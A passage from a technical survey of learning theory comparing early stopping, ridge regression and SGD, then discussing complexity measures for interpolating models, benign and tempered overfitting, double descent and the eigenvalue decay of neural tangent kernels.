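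To prove the bound for gradient descent, Wu and colleagues treat it as ridge regression with a different penalty p_i in each direction. They show that s_i + p_i lies between (s_i + 1/t)/2 and s_i + 2/t. Handling new inputs takes extra work because the sample and the true distribution have different eigenvectors.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The features along different eigendirections are independent and have no heavy tails.
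- The label noise has mean zero and a variance of order σ².
- The average squared value of the target is at most a fixed multiple of σ².
- The step size is at most 1/s_1.
- The components of θ* are random and uncorrelated, but may have any variances.

The last assumption is mostly technical. A similar result holds for a fixed target if the features have symmetric distributions.

The proof handles very weak penalties separately. If D is a large fraction of n, ridge regression has fitted so much noise that its error is at least of order σ². Gradient descent can then stop at t = 0 and predict zero everywhere, and the third assumption ensures that its error is at most a constant factor larger than ridge's. If D is a smaller fraction of n, gradient descent stops at t = 1/λ.

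The comparison does not hold in reverse, since ridge does worse than early stopping when a = 2 and r = 2. It also covers only penalties of zero or more. For some problems the best penalty is negative, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would still do about as well as ridge there with step sizes between 1/s_1 and 2/s_1.

### Using each example only once

One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters using one example at a time and uses each example only once, so training ends after n steps and the total training time is at most of order n. This is too short for hard targets, those with r below (a − 1)/(2a), because their best stopping time, n^(a/(1+2ar)), exceeds n. On these targets, the error of one-pass SGD falls only as n^(−2r), up to logarithmic factors.

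For a = 2 the three methods have these rate exponents:

| Source condition r | Gradient descent | Best-tuned ridge | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

SGD does worse than ridge regression on hard targets because it cannot train for long enough, but better on easy ones because ridge regression saturates. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou et al., 2021) shows that, on a broad class of problems, SGD needs at most logarithmically more examples than ridge regression to do as well, whereas ridge regression needs quadratically more than SGD for some of these problems.

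Multiple passes over the data help SGD on hard targets. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) studies SGD that draws examples repeatedly from the same training set. For a = 2 and r = 0.125, the best number of passes grows as n^(1/3), or about 100 passes for a million examples. Up to that number, repeated examples are almost as useful as new ones. With the best number of passes, the error falls as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for a single pass.

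This kind of SGD never has a lower expected error than full gradient descent with the same step sizes. Its average over the random draws is the gradient descent solution, so the randomness only adds error. But each gradient descent step uses all n examples, so it takes far more computation than an SGD step.

One-pass SGD can nevertheless beat gradient descent by more than a constant factor. Wu and colleagues construct an example with one useful direction, with eigenvalue n^(−0.9), and at least n² useless ones, whose eigenvalues add up to about 1. The whole target, with an average squared value of 1, lies along the useful direction. The tail mass is then about 1/n, so gradient descent leaves at least about

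n^(−1)/n^(−0.9) = n^(−0.1)

of the signal unfitted, and its error is at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time. This holds even without label noise. The model has used the useless features, which are almost unique to each training input, to fit part of the labels, and this part doesn't carry over to new inputs.

The error of one-pass SGD is only of order (log n)/n. Each step uses a fresh example, so on average it is a gradient step on the true error, and the tail mass does not slow SGD down.

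However, with the step sizes in the theorem, SGD overtakes fully trained gradient descent only when the number of examples n reaches roughly 10³⁰. SGD's squared bias is roughly exp(−n^0.1/log n), which is about 0.75 for a million examples, while the error of fully trained gradient descent is about 0.04.

Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD if the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large jumps. More precisely, for any threshold below μ_1, the sum of the eigenvalues under it, divided by the threshold, must be at most a constant times the number of eigenvalues above it. Power-law spectra with a > 1 and exponentially falling spectra meet this condition, but the example above violates it.

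### Why ridge regression can still be the best method

Tuned ridge regression is optimal for signals with no preferred direction. This is consistent with the results on saturation, because these signals are hard to learn and saturation affects only easier ones. If all components of θ* have variance τ², then g_i² averages τ²μ_i, which falls as i^(−a). This corresponds to a source condition just below r = (a − 1)/(2a), which is always less than 1/2, while saturation begins only above r = 1.

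For a = 2 this value is 1/4, and the errors of gradient descent and ridge regression both fall as n^(−1/2). Ridge regression's error is lower only by the small constant factor that Ali and colleagues bounded.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* gives an exact classification example in which ridge regression can beat early stopping. The inputs lie on a sphere whose dimension grows in proportion to n, the true rule is the sign of a random linear function, and a fraction of the training labels are random. The best filter has the ridge form s/(s + c), where c depends only on the fraction of random labels. If the linear part of the kernel is strong enough relative to the rest, ridge regression with a positive penalty reproduces this filter exactly. Gradient flow cannot match it at any stopping time, although the differences in test error are small. In regression simulations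 by Paik and colleagues, the two methods' lowest errors were also close in every setting, and neither method was consistently better.

Ridge regression's advantage for such signals also depends on how finely one can tune the penalty. Richards and colleagues compared the two methods with only k candidate settings each. For eigenvalue exponents below 1, gradient descent had the advantage whether the ridge penalties were spaced evenly or logarithmically. For exponents above 1, as in the power-law spectra considered here, ridge regression comes closer to the optimum, and its relative advantage grows at least as fast as k².

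## What does complexity mean once the model fits every training label?

A model that fits every training label has n effective degrees of freedom and an expected in-sample error of 2σ², whatever its kernel. Two such models can still make very different predictions at new inputs, so statisticians compare them by measuring how strongly those predictions respond to the training labels.

An approximate formula for the out-of-sample error of kernel models shows that interpolating models have the same total complexity, n (the number of training examples), but divide it differently among the kernel's eigenfunctions. Label noise does little harm if the share that goes to eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues is spread thinly over very many of them.

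### The weights behind a prediction

At any input x, a linear smoother predicts f(x) = w(x)·y, where y is the vector of n training labels and w(x) is a vector of n weights. Label noise with variance σ² gives this prediction a variance of σ²‖w(x)‖². For an interpolating kernel model, w(x) = K⁻¹k(X, x), where k(X, x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs.

In the two-point example, the training inputs have a kernel value of 0.8 with each other. A new input with a kernel value of 0.9 to both has weights (0.5, 0.5), so its prediction averages the two labels and has half the variance of a single label. A new input with kernel values 0.7 and 0.3 has weights (1.28, −0.72), and its prediction has 2.15 times the variance of a single label. This second prediction depends on the difference between the labels, which the model magnifies because the eigenvalue for that difference is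 small.

Curth and colleagues define a parameter count as n times the average of ‖w(x)‖² over a chosen set of inputs. On the training inputs, this equals the variance count, which is n for every interpolating model, but on new inputs it can be far above or below n.

They tested the count on linear regression with random Fourier features, which are random waves computed from the input, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When there were more features than images, they chose the interpolating solution with the shortest parameter vector, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. As they added features, both the count on new inputs and the test error fell.

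### Matching a model to least squares

Patil and colleagues extend their interpretation of df as a number of least-squares features to new inputs. They ask how many features would give least squares the same gap between test error and training error as the model has. With d Gaussian features and a true function that is linear in them, least squares has an expected training error of σ²(1 − d/n) and a test error of σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). The gap is therefore

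σ² [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)].

The complexity of any other model is the value of d at which least squares has the same gap. This value always lies between 0 and n − 1, because the least-squares gap grows without limit as d approaches n − 1.

The measure has two versions. One uses the real labels, so a poor match between model and target adds to the complexity. The other trains the model on pure noise, so it measures only the model's tendency to overfit. An interpolating smoother has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training error on pure noise is σ²(1 + E‖w(x)‖²). This gap is at least σ² even if the weights at new inputs are tiny, so by this measure every interpolating model has d of at least about 0.38n when n is large.

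Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that both measures are implicitly defined by the test error, so they cannot independently explain it. This criticism is fair for the version that uses real labels, which requires an estimate of the test error, but weaker for the squared length of the weights, which can be calculated before seeing any labels. Still, σ²‖w(x)‖² is the variance part of the test error, so the squared length will usually rise and fall with the test error.

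### A fixed total to divide

Suppose an interpolating model is fitted to noise-free values of φ_i, the i-th eigenfunction of the kernel operator, scaled so that its average square is 1. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of φ_i as E[φ_i(x)f(x)], where f is the fitted function and x is a new input. It is the fraction of φ_i that the model reproduces across the input distribution.

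For ridge regression, the fitted function is k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹φ_i(X). Since the average of φ_i(x)k(x, x_j) over x is μ_i φ_i(x_j), the learnability is

μ_i φ_i(X)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹φ_i(X).

The kernel matrix K is the sum of μ_i φ_i(X)φ_i(X)ᵀ over all i, so the learnabilities sum to the trace of K(K + nλI)⁻¹, which is the ordinary degrees of freedom. At λ = 0 this total is n for any kernel with an invertible kernel matrix, so a kernel that learns some eigenfunctions better than another does must learn others worse.

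### The implicit ridge and the test error

Simon and colleagues estimate how the model divides this total. The average learnability of φ_i is approximately

L_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ),

which is the ridge shrinkage factor with the population eigenvalue μ_i and a new penalty κ. This penalty, the implicit ridge, is the positive solution of

Σ μ_i/(μ_i + κ) + nλ/κ = n.

κ is always at least λ. Even when λ = 0, κ is positive if the kernel has more than n nonzero eigenvalues, because the factors L_i must add up to n, so they can't all be 1.

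The approximate test error follows from two facts. The model misses a fraction 1 − L_i of the target's component g_i, and the fitted coefficient of φ_i varies between training sets with variance L_i²/n times the test error itself. Unlearned signal adds to this variance in the same way as label noise. Writing E for the test error,

E = Σ (1 − L_i)² g_i² + σ² + (E/n) Σ L_i².

Solving for E gives

E = [Σ (1 − L_i)² g_i² + σ²] × n/(n − Σ L_i²).

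The multiplier on the right, called the cost of overfitting, is large when the model gives about n eigenfunctions a factor near 1 and the rest a factor near 0, since Σ L_i² is then close to n. It is close to 1 when Σ L_i² is much smaller than n.

According to Simon and colleagues, Sollich derived an estimate of this kind in 2001, and Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) obtained it with methods from statistical physics. The derivations treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian features, which they are not. The predictions still agreed closely with experiments on synthetic data and on small subsets of two image datasets, for NTK regression and for trained networks of width 500. For linear ridge regression, Patil and colleagues prove corresponding formulas in the limit where n and the number of features grow together.

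The population eigenvalues and the target are unknown in practice. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, use an estimator that Jacot and co-workers derived in 2020, which needs only the kernel matrix, the labels and λ. In the notation used here, it simplifies to

test error ≈ training error/(1 − df/n)².

For an interpolating model, the generalized cross-validation score is zero divided by zero, but it has a finite limit, n yᵀK⁻²y/(tr K⁻¹)², as λ shrinks to zero. The ordinary degrees of freedom can therefore still help predict the test error just short of interpolation.

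### A worked example

Suppose we fit a model with p features to 100 training examples, with noise variance 1 and no ridge penalty. Ten of the features are strong, each with population eigenvalue 1. The other p − 10 are weak, with equal eigenvalues that sum to 1. The target depends only on the strong features and has a squared component of 1 along each.

For p = 1,010, each weak eigenvalue is 0.001, and solving for κ gives 0.0101. The ten strong factors are 0.99 each and add up to 9.9. The 1,000 weak factors are 0.090 each and add up to 90.1. The squared factors add up to 9.8 for the strong group and 8.1 for the weak group, so the multiplier is 100/(100 − 17.9) = 1.22. The model misses almost none of the signal, and the test error is 1.22.

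The next table repeats this calculation for other values of p. The last two columns show the complexity at new inputs, first as n times the average squared length of the weights, then as the number of least-squares features that would give the same gap on pure noise.

| Features p | Implicit ridge κ | Factor of a weak feature | Test error | Count from the weights | Matching least-squares features |
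|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none | 1.11 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 900 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit | 100 |
| 110 | 0.0011 | 0.90 | 11.1 | 1,011 | 91 |
| 210 | 0.0061 | 0.45 | 2.02 | 102 | 59 |
| 1,010 | 0.0101 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 22 | 44 |
| 10,010 | 0.0110 | 0.009 | 1.12 | 12 | 41 |

These values are approximations for large n and are least accurate near p = 100. With Gaussian features, for example, the exact error at p = 90 is 11.

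With 10,010 features, the model fits all 100 noisy labels and predicts new ones about as well as least squares on the ten useful features alone. The two counts differ greatly for this model. The squared length of its weights is close to that of the ten-feature model, but the matching count is 41 because it also depends on training error, which is zero here.

### How weak directions act as a penalty

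As explained in the previous section, many weak directions together act like a ridge penalty equal to the tail mass, which is their total eigenvalue divided by n. This also follows from the equation for κ, where each weak direction contributes about μ_i/κ and an explicit penalty λ contributes nλ/κ.

In the example, this penalty is 1/100 = 0.01. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 on the ten strong features alone has a test error of 1.11, almost the same as the interpolating model with 10,010 features.

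The interpolating model still fits the noise. Because the weak features of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, its fit is roughly a ridge fit plus a narrow spike at each training input. The spikes bring the training error to zero, but a new input rarely falls within one.

Patil and colleagues explain that this built-in penalty is also why the best explicit λ can be zero or negative when there are many more features than examples.

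### When fitting noise is harmless, and when it is ruinous

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when interpolation comes close to the best possible test error. Up to constant factors, noise adds σ²D/n to the error, where D is the effective dimension for unlimited training from the previous section. In the example with p = 10,010, D is about 11, so the added error is 0.11 by this formula, close to the 0.12 in the table.

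Overfitting is benign only if D/n is small, which requires many more weak directions than examples, and those directions must have similar eigenvalues. The sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, must also be small compared with n, or the implicit penalty erases the signal. These requirements conflict, and if the kernel stays fixed while n grows, very few spectra satisfy both. Among spectra of the form i^(−a)/(ln(i + 1))^β, overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and β > 1, so that the sum of the eigenvalues is only just finite.

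Benign overfitting is much easier if the number of features can grow with n. Even if the main eigenvalues fall exponentially, adding a small, equal amount of variance in many more than n directions is enough, provided the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort interpolating models into three groups by their test error as n grows without limit:

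- Benign overfitting, where the test error approaches σ².
- Tempered overfitting, where it approaches a finite value above σ².
- Catastrophic overfitting, where it grows without limit.

Kernels with a power-law spectrum are tempered. If μ_i = i^(−a), the test error of the interpolating model approaches aσ². The test-error formula gives a short derivation. An integral approximation shows that Σ L_i is proportional to κ^(−1/a), and differentiating L_i with respect to ln κ gives −L_i(1 − L_i). Together these imply

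Σ L_i(1 − L_i) = (1/a) Σ L_i = n/a.

So Σ L_i² = n(1 − 1/a), and the multiplier is n/(n/a) = a. As n grows, the unlearned signal vanishes and the error approaches aσ². For a = 2, interpolation doubles the error to 2σ², which is also the limit for predicting with the label of the nearest training input.

For the Laplace kernel, and for the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network on a sphere, Mallinar and colleagues give a = (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. The limiting error is then (1 + 1/d)σ², so overfitting does little harm when d is large. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its overfitting is catastrophic when it interpolates. In simulations with pure-noise labels on a sphere, its test error rose with n, though the rise began at larger n in higher dimensions. Adding δI to K, with δ > 0 held fixed as n grows, makes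 overfitting benign for all these kernels.

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a test for a fixed kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues. Let r_k be the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the (k+1)-th. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if the ratio tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. For power-law eigenvalues with exponent a, the limit is a − 1 and the added error is (a − 1)σ².

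Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in neural networks, though no theorem covers the networks they tested. They trained a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, to fit every label in a two-class image dataset after flipping some of the labels. As the training set grew, the test error approached a limit above zero, and this limit rose with the fraction of labels flipped.

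### Double descent in model size

In the worked example, the test error rises as p approaches n = 100 and falls beyond it. This pattern, known as double descent, occurs with many models. Here the first ten features capture the whole target, so the table omits the first descent, which comes from adding useful features to a model that is too small.

The test-error formula shows why the error peaks at p = n. There are then just enough features to fit the labels, so every factor has to be 1 and Σ L_i² reaches n. Beyond the peak, the factors still sum to n but are spread over more features, so Σ L_i² falls below n. A peak therefore needs a sharp drop in the eigenvalues near the n-th, which a kernel with an infinite power-law spectrum doesn't have. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak.

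More data can also increase the error for a reason unrelated to this peak. Simon and colleagues show that, without a ridge penalty, the first few training examples raise the error for any target φ_i whose eigenvalue is below Σ μ_j²/(2 Σ μ_j). This happens because the model fits those examples with eigenfunctions that have larger eigenvalues and are easier to learn. For μ_i = i^(−2), the threshold is 0.33, so the error rises for every eigenfunction except the first.

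Curth and colleagues argue that double descent doesn't contradict the traditional U-shaped curve of error against complexity, because the parameter count combines the number of fitted dimensions with the number of extra features. They prove that, when p exceeds n, the minimum-norm interpolating solution is the same as least squares on n principal components of the features. Adding features beyond n therefore improves the n components the model uses without adding fitted dimensions.

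Increasing only the number of components gave a U-shaped error curve, while increasing only the number of excess features gave an error that kept falling. Switching between the two at different points could move the peak, remove it or create several. Decision trees and boosting gave similar results. Plotting test error against the effective number of parameters at new inputs folded the second descent back into a U-shaped curve.

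Allerbo and Schön reply that such folding is inevitable with a measure built from the test error. Their own measure is 1 − E[k̄(x, x')²], where k̄ is the kernel scaled so that k̄(x, x) = 1, and x and x' are independent inputs. This equals 1 minus the sum of the squared eigenvalues of k̄, so it is close to 1 if k̄ has many small eigenvalues. It does not depend on the labels or, for a fixed kernel, on the training time.

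With this measure on the horizontal axis, they still found double descent for random Fourier features and random forests, but not for neural networks or gradient boosting. The disagreement is partly about what complexity means, since Allerbo and Schön measure what the kernel allows the model to fit, while Curth and colleagues measure how the fitted model responds to noise.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the effective parameters of neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and concluded that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions at new inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a residual network and a linear model. However, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear when researchers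 scale up language models, possibly because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent already regularise them.

### The largest sample a procedure can fit

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples on which its average training error is at most ε. The procedure includes the optimiser and the training time as well as the network. They used ε = 0.1 but had no principled way to choose it.

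They hypothesised that increasing this complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above n, but may raise the error when the complexity is close to n. Their experiments on image classification and translation supported this. The test error peaked, or at least levelled off, where the networks could just fit the training data, and the peak was higher when some labels were wrong. Label noise, data augmentation and more training examples all moved the peak towards larger networks. As a result, some translation models did worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

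Unlike df, effective model complexity is not defined for a particular set of n inputs and has no upper limit. It is infinite for a Gaussian kernel model trained indefinitely, because the model can fit any number of distinct inputs.

For kernel gradient flow on pure-noise labels, one can calculate both the effective degrees of freedom, df, and the effective model complexity. The expected training error at time t, as a fraction of the noise variance, is 1 − df(2t)/n. With an error threshold of ε = 0.1, the procedure therefore fits n examples if df(2t) is at least 0.9n. If the kernel eigenvalues are s_i = i^(−2) and t = 10,000, this holds up to n = 146, which is the effective model complexity. At that time, df is 113 with 146 training examples and about 176 with 10,000, while the effective model complexity is 146 in both cases.

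Effective model complexity also depends on the labels. If the target lies mostly along the leading eigenvectors, the model can fit more examples to the same relative accuracy, so its effective model complexity is larger, but df does not change. Allerbo and Schön add that effective model complexity is often impossible to compute in practice, especially for models with far more parameters than examples.

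### What carries over to finite training time

Two of these results hold exactly for gradient flow at any training time t. The first is that the eigenfunctions' learnabilities have a fixed total at each t. Replacing (K + nλI)⁻¹ in the earlier calculation with K⁻¹(I − exp(−tK/n)) shows that this total is df(t), which increases with t up to the limit of n.

The second is the squared length of the weights at a new input, which is

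‖w_t(x)‖² = Σ (1 − exp(−t s_i))² ψ_i(x)²,

where ψ_i extends the eigenvector u_i to all inputs, as before. Every term grows with t, so the variance of a kernel model's predictions never falls as training continues. In the two-point example, the input with kernel values 0.7 and 0.3 has a squared length of 0.46 at t = 5, compared with 2.15 at the end of training.

The test-error formula is different because its derivation uses the ridge form of the factors. Simon and colleagues approximate gradient flow by ridge regression with λ = 1/t and find two regimes for power-law spectra. Let κ_0 be the implicit ridge at λ = 0. When t is much less than 1/κ_0, κ is close to 1/t, the training and test errors are nearly equal, and more data barely helps. When t is much greater than 1/κ_0, the model has nearly interpolated the data, and only more data can lower κ. For μ_i = i^(−2), κ_0 is about (π/(2n))²,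 so with 1,000 examples the transition occurs at about t = 400,000.

This matches what Nakkiran and co-workers observed in 2020 and called the deep bootstrap. Networks trained for the same number of steps performed about equally well whatever the size of their training set, until those with smaller sets had nearly interpolated them. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a residual network on CIFAR-10 and with ridge regression on images of handwritten digits.

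Ridge regression saturates on easy targets, so using its formula as a stand-in for early stopping can overstate the early-stopped model's error. Simon and colleagues also cite Ghosh and co-workers (2022), who analyze kernel gradient flow directly for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere.

The matching measure of Patil and colleagues needs no such formula and works for any model at any training time. One can estimate the test error of a partly trained model by cross-validation, subtract its training error and solve for d. This also requires an estimate of the noise variance, which Patil and colleagues consider at least as hard to obtain as the test error.

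## What eigenvalues does a neural tangent kernel have, and what complexity do they imply?

For a fully connected ReLU network in the fixed-kernel regime with d-dimensional inputs, the i-th largest NTK eigenvalue decays as i^(−(d+1)/d) at any fixed depth. The effective degrees of freedom therefore grow with training time as t^(d/(d+1)), which is √t for d = 1 and almost proportional to t for large d. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the input space, so the network learns smooth functions first.

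### Why the eigenfunctions are waves

The theory is simplest for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Let d be the dimension of the sphere's surface, so a circle has d = 1 and each input has d + 1 coordinates. The starting weights come from a normal distribution with no preferred direction, so rotating two inputs together does not change their kernel value. The NTK therefore depends only on the angle between them.

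For inputs on a circle, let κ(φ) be the kernel value of two inputs separated by angle φ. The kernel operator maps cos(kθ) to the average of κ(φ) cos(kθ + kφ) over all angles φ. The cosine expands to cos(kθ)cos(kφ) − sin(kθ)sin(kφ), and the sine term averages to zero because κ(φ) = κ(−φ), leaving cos(kθ) times the average of κ(φ)cos(kφ). So cos(kθ) is an eigenfunction with this average as its eigenvalue, and sin(kθ) has the same eigenvalue.

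On higher-dimensional spheres, spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines. They are polynomials in the coordinates, and their degree k acts as a frequency. The degree-0 harmonic is constant, the degree-1 harmonics are linear, and harmonics of higher degree oscillate more. All harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that trains only its hidden weights and biases. On the circle its kernel is

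κ(φ) = (1/4π)(1 + cos φ)(π − |φ|).

Averaging this against cos(kφ) gives an eigenvalue of 1/(2π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards, and (k² + 1)/(2π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards. The time 1/s, at which the model has fitted 63% of a component, rises steeply with the frequency:

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue s | Time 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.0056 | 178 |
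| 5 | 0.0020 | 493 |
| 10 | 0.00052 | 1,915 |

Without biases, a network this shallow has zero eigenvalues for the odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so it can never learn those waves.

Researchers call this preference for low frequencies spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups observed it concurrently in ordinary neural networks, and the explanation through the NTK came later. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves that a wide enough network with one hidden layer fits the leading NTK eigenfunctions at speeds set by their eigenvalues, whatever the labels are. This holds even if the network is too narrow to fit the remaining directions.

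They also trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 inputs from a sphere in 10 dimensions. The target was a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, and the network learned them in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients. It also learned the lower degrees first with three non-uniform input distributions, for which the harmonics are not exact eigenfunctions.

### How fast the eigenvalues fall

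The eigenvalues' decay rate comes from a kink in the kernel. A ReLU unit contributes to the kernel's main term only if it is active for both inputs. For inputs separated by an angle φ, the fraction of units active for both is (π − |φ|)/(2π), which falls linearly on either side of φ = 0. A kink like this makes the Fourier coefficients fall as k^(−2), so the eigenvalues on the circle decay at that rate.

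Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, derived the rate for every d. In the notation used here, the eigenvalue for degree k falls as k^(−(d+1)). The number of harmonics of degree k grows as k^(d−1), so the total up to degree k is of order k^d. The i-th largest eigenvalue therefore belongs to a degree of about i^(1/d) and is of order i^(−(d+1)/d).

They found the same rate at every fixed depth. Each extra layer applies a new function to the kernel of the layers below. Near φ = 0 this function is nearly linear, and its nonlinear parts are smoother than the kink, so the kink remains. The exponent therefore stays the same and only the constant changes. With the kernel rescaled to keep k(x, x) fixed, the constant grows in proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the depth has about the same effect on high frequencies as doubling the training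 time.

Bietti and Bach also ran ridge regression with NTKs of two to five layers on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53%, as expected if depth barely matters.

The result does not hold if depth grows without limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that the rescaled kernel matrix K then approaches a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 in every other entry. The constant eigenvector of K/n, which corresponds to the average label, has an eigenvalue of about 1/4, and the other n − 1 eigenvalues all equal 3/(4n). A new input has the same kernel value, 1/4, with every training input, so the fully trained model predicts roughly the average label for every input outside the training set.

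The activation function affects eigenvalue decay more than depth does. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) classifies activations by the first derivative that jumps at zero. If this is the s-th derivative, the eigenvalue for degree k falls as k^(−(d+2s−1)). ReLU, leaky ReLU and SELU have s = 1, while the smoother CELU has s = 2. For activations with no jump in any derivative, such as tanh and GELU, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, so the degrees of freedom grow more slowly than any power of t. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes learning high frequencies with such activations as prohibitively slow in the kernel regime.

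The NTK's slow rate at high frequencies makes it hard to learn a target that oscillates quickly, even one with a simple construction. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies a triangle wave that a network of depth L and width 2 can represent exactly. Each layer doubles the number of peaks, so the wave has frequency 2^(L−1). Ridge regression with the NTK needs at least on the order of 4^L examples to learn it, while the best possible method needs only a number polynomial in L. This gap shows that the kernel's eigenvalues measure complexity by smoothness alone. Ordinary training may not find the wave either, since gradient descent is known to fit it poorly.

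### Inputs that are not uniform on a sphere

Real inputs rarely lie uniformly on a sphere. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the eigenvalue decay rate i^(−(d+1)/d) to inputs with d coordinates drawn from a broad range of distributions, including those with a bounded density on a bounded region.

The first step of their proof is to map the inputs to a sphere. A network with biases treats an input x as the longer vector (x, 1), which lies on the upper half of a d-dimensional sphere once it is rescaled to length one. The rescaling changes the input distribution and the size of the kernel, but bounded changes of this kind don't affect the decay rate. The second step is to prove that a rotation-invariant kernel keeps its decay rate when the inputs cover only part of the sphere. This is harder because the harmonics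 are not orthogonal there.

Basri and colleagues show that, for inputs on the circle, the local frequency of the eigenfunctions is proportional to the square root of the input density. In a region four times as dense as another, the network learns waves of twice the frequency in the same training time. A single stopping time therefore smooths the fit unevenly. By the time the network has learned a slow trend in a sparse region, it may already have fitted fast-varying noise in a dense one.

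### Degrees of freedom during training

With a = (d + 1)/d, the general growth law becomes

df(t) ≈ Γ(1/(d + 1)) × (ct)^(d/(d+1)),

where c is the constant in front of the power law. The gamma factor is 1.77 for d = 1 and 10.5 for d = 10. To compare the two cases, suppose that the power law holds exactly, that k(x, x) = 1 and that n is very large. The eigenvalues then sum to 1, so c is 0.61 for d = 1 and 0.094 for d = 10.

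| Training time t | df, d = 1 | df, d = 10 | Variance count, d = 1 | Variance count, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 81 | 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 656 | 26 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 5,320 | 81 | 650 |

Training ten times as long multiplies the degrees of freedom by 3.2 for d = 1 and by 8.1 for d = 10. At t = 100, the variance counts, 2df(t) − df(2t), differ much less between d = 1 and d = 10 than the degrees of freedom do. For d = 10, only about eight eigenvalues exceed 1/t at that point, and more than 90% of the degrees of freedom come from directions that the model has barely begun to fit. Together these directions make df large, but their squared shrinkage factors are tiny, so they add little variance to the fitted values.

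For d = 10, the power law describes realistic datasets poorly because it applies to degrees k well above d, and a 10-dimensional sphere has 277,134 harmonics of degree 10 or less. With fewer examples than that, the eigenvalues instead form steps, with 1, 11, 65 and 275 harmonics at degrees 0 to 3. Cao and colleagues give a separate bound for degrees well below d, where the eigenvalues are larger than the k^(−(d+1)) formula gives.

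For the one-dimensional kernel of Basri and colleagues, the law works well even at short times. The kernel's large-k eigenvalues give c = 2/π², so the law predicts 8.0 degrees of freedom at t = 100, while summing the exact factors gives 8.6.

### The best stopping time

Suppose the target lies in the kernel's function space, so that the source condition is r = 1/2. With a = (d + 1)/d, the stopping time that balances bias against variance is then

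t = n^((d+1)/(2d+1)),

and the error is of order 1/t = n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)).

For d = 1 the error falls as n^(−2/3), and for d = 10 as n^(−11/21), or about n^(−0.52). Halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data for d = 1 and 3.8 times as much for d = 10. The error falls faster than n^(−1/2) for every d, but the target must be smoother as d grows. For ReLU networks, the function space contains functions with roughly (d + 1)/2 derivatives, so a target in 10 dimensions must have more than five.

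Li and colleagues, using the same loss, prove that a wide ReLU network stopped at this time reaches this error, and that no method has a better rate over all such targets. Their theorem also covers harder and easier targets, at the general rate given earlier for power-law spectra.

The theorem requires the network to be close to the kernel model at all inputs simultaneously. Li and colleagues prove this for networks with several hidden layers, on any bounded region of inputs. Their bound on the gap shrinks with the width m only as m^(−1/12), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes a network about 4,000 times as wide. The true gap may be much smaller.

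*Regularization Matters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rate for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a penalty on its weights. The paper writes the rate as n^(−d/(2d−1)) because its d is the number of input coordinates, which is one more than the dimension of the sphere the inputs lie on. Li and colleagues point out a gap in the proof. It relies on the network approaching the kernel model at each input separately, which does not control the error averaged over all inputs. They also note that such a penalty saturates on easier targets, as ridge regression does.

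### What happens without regularisation

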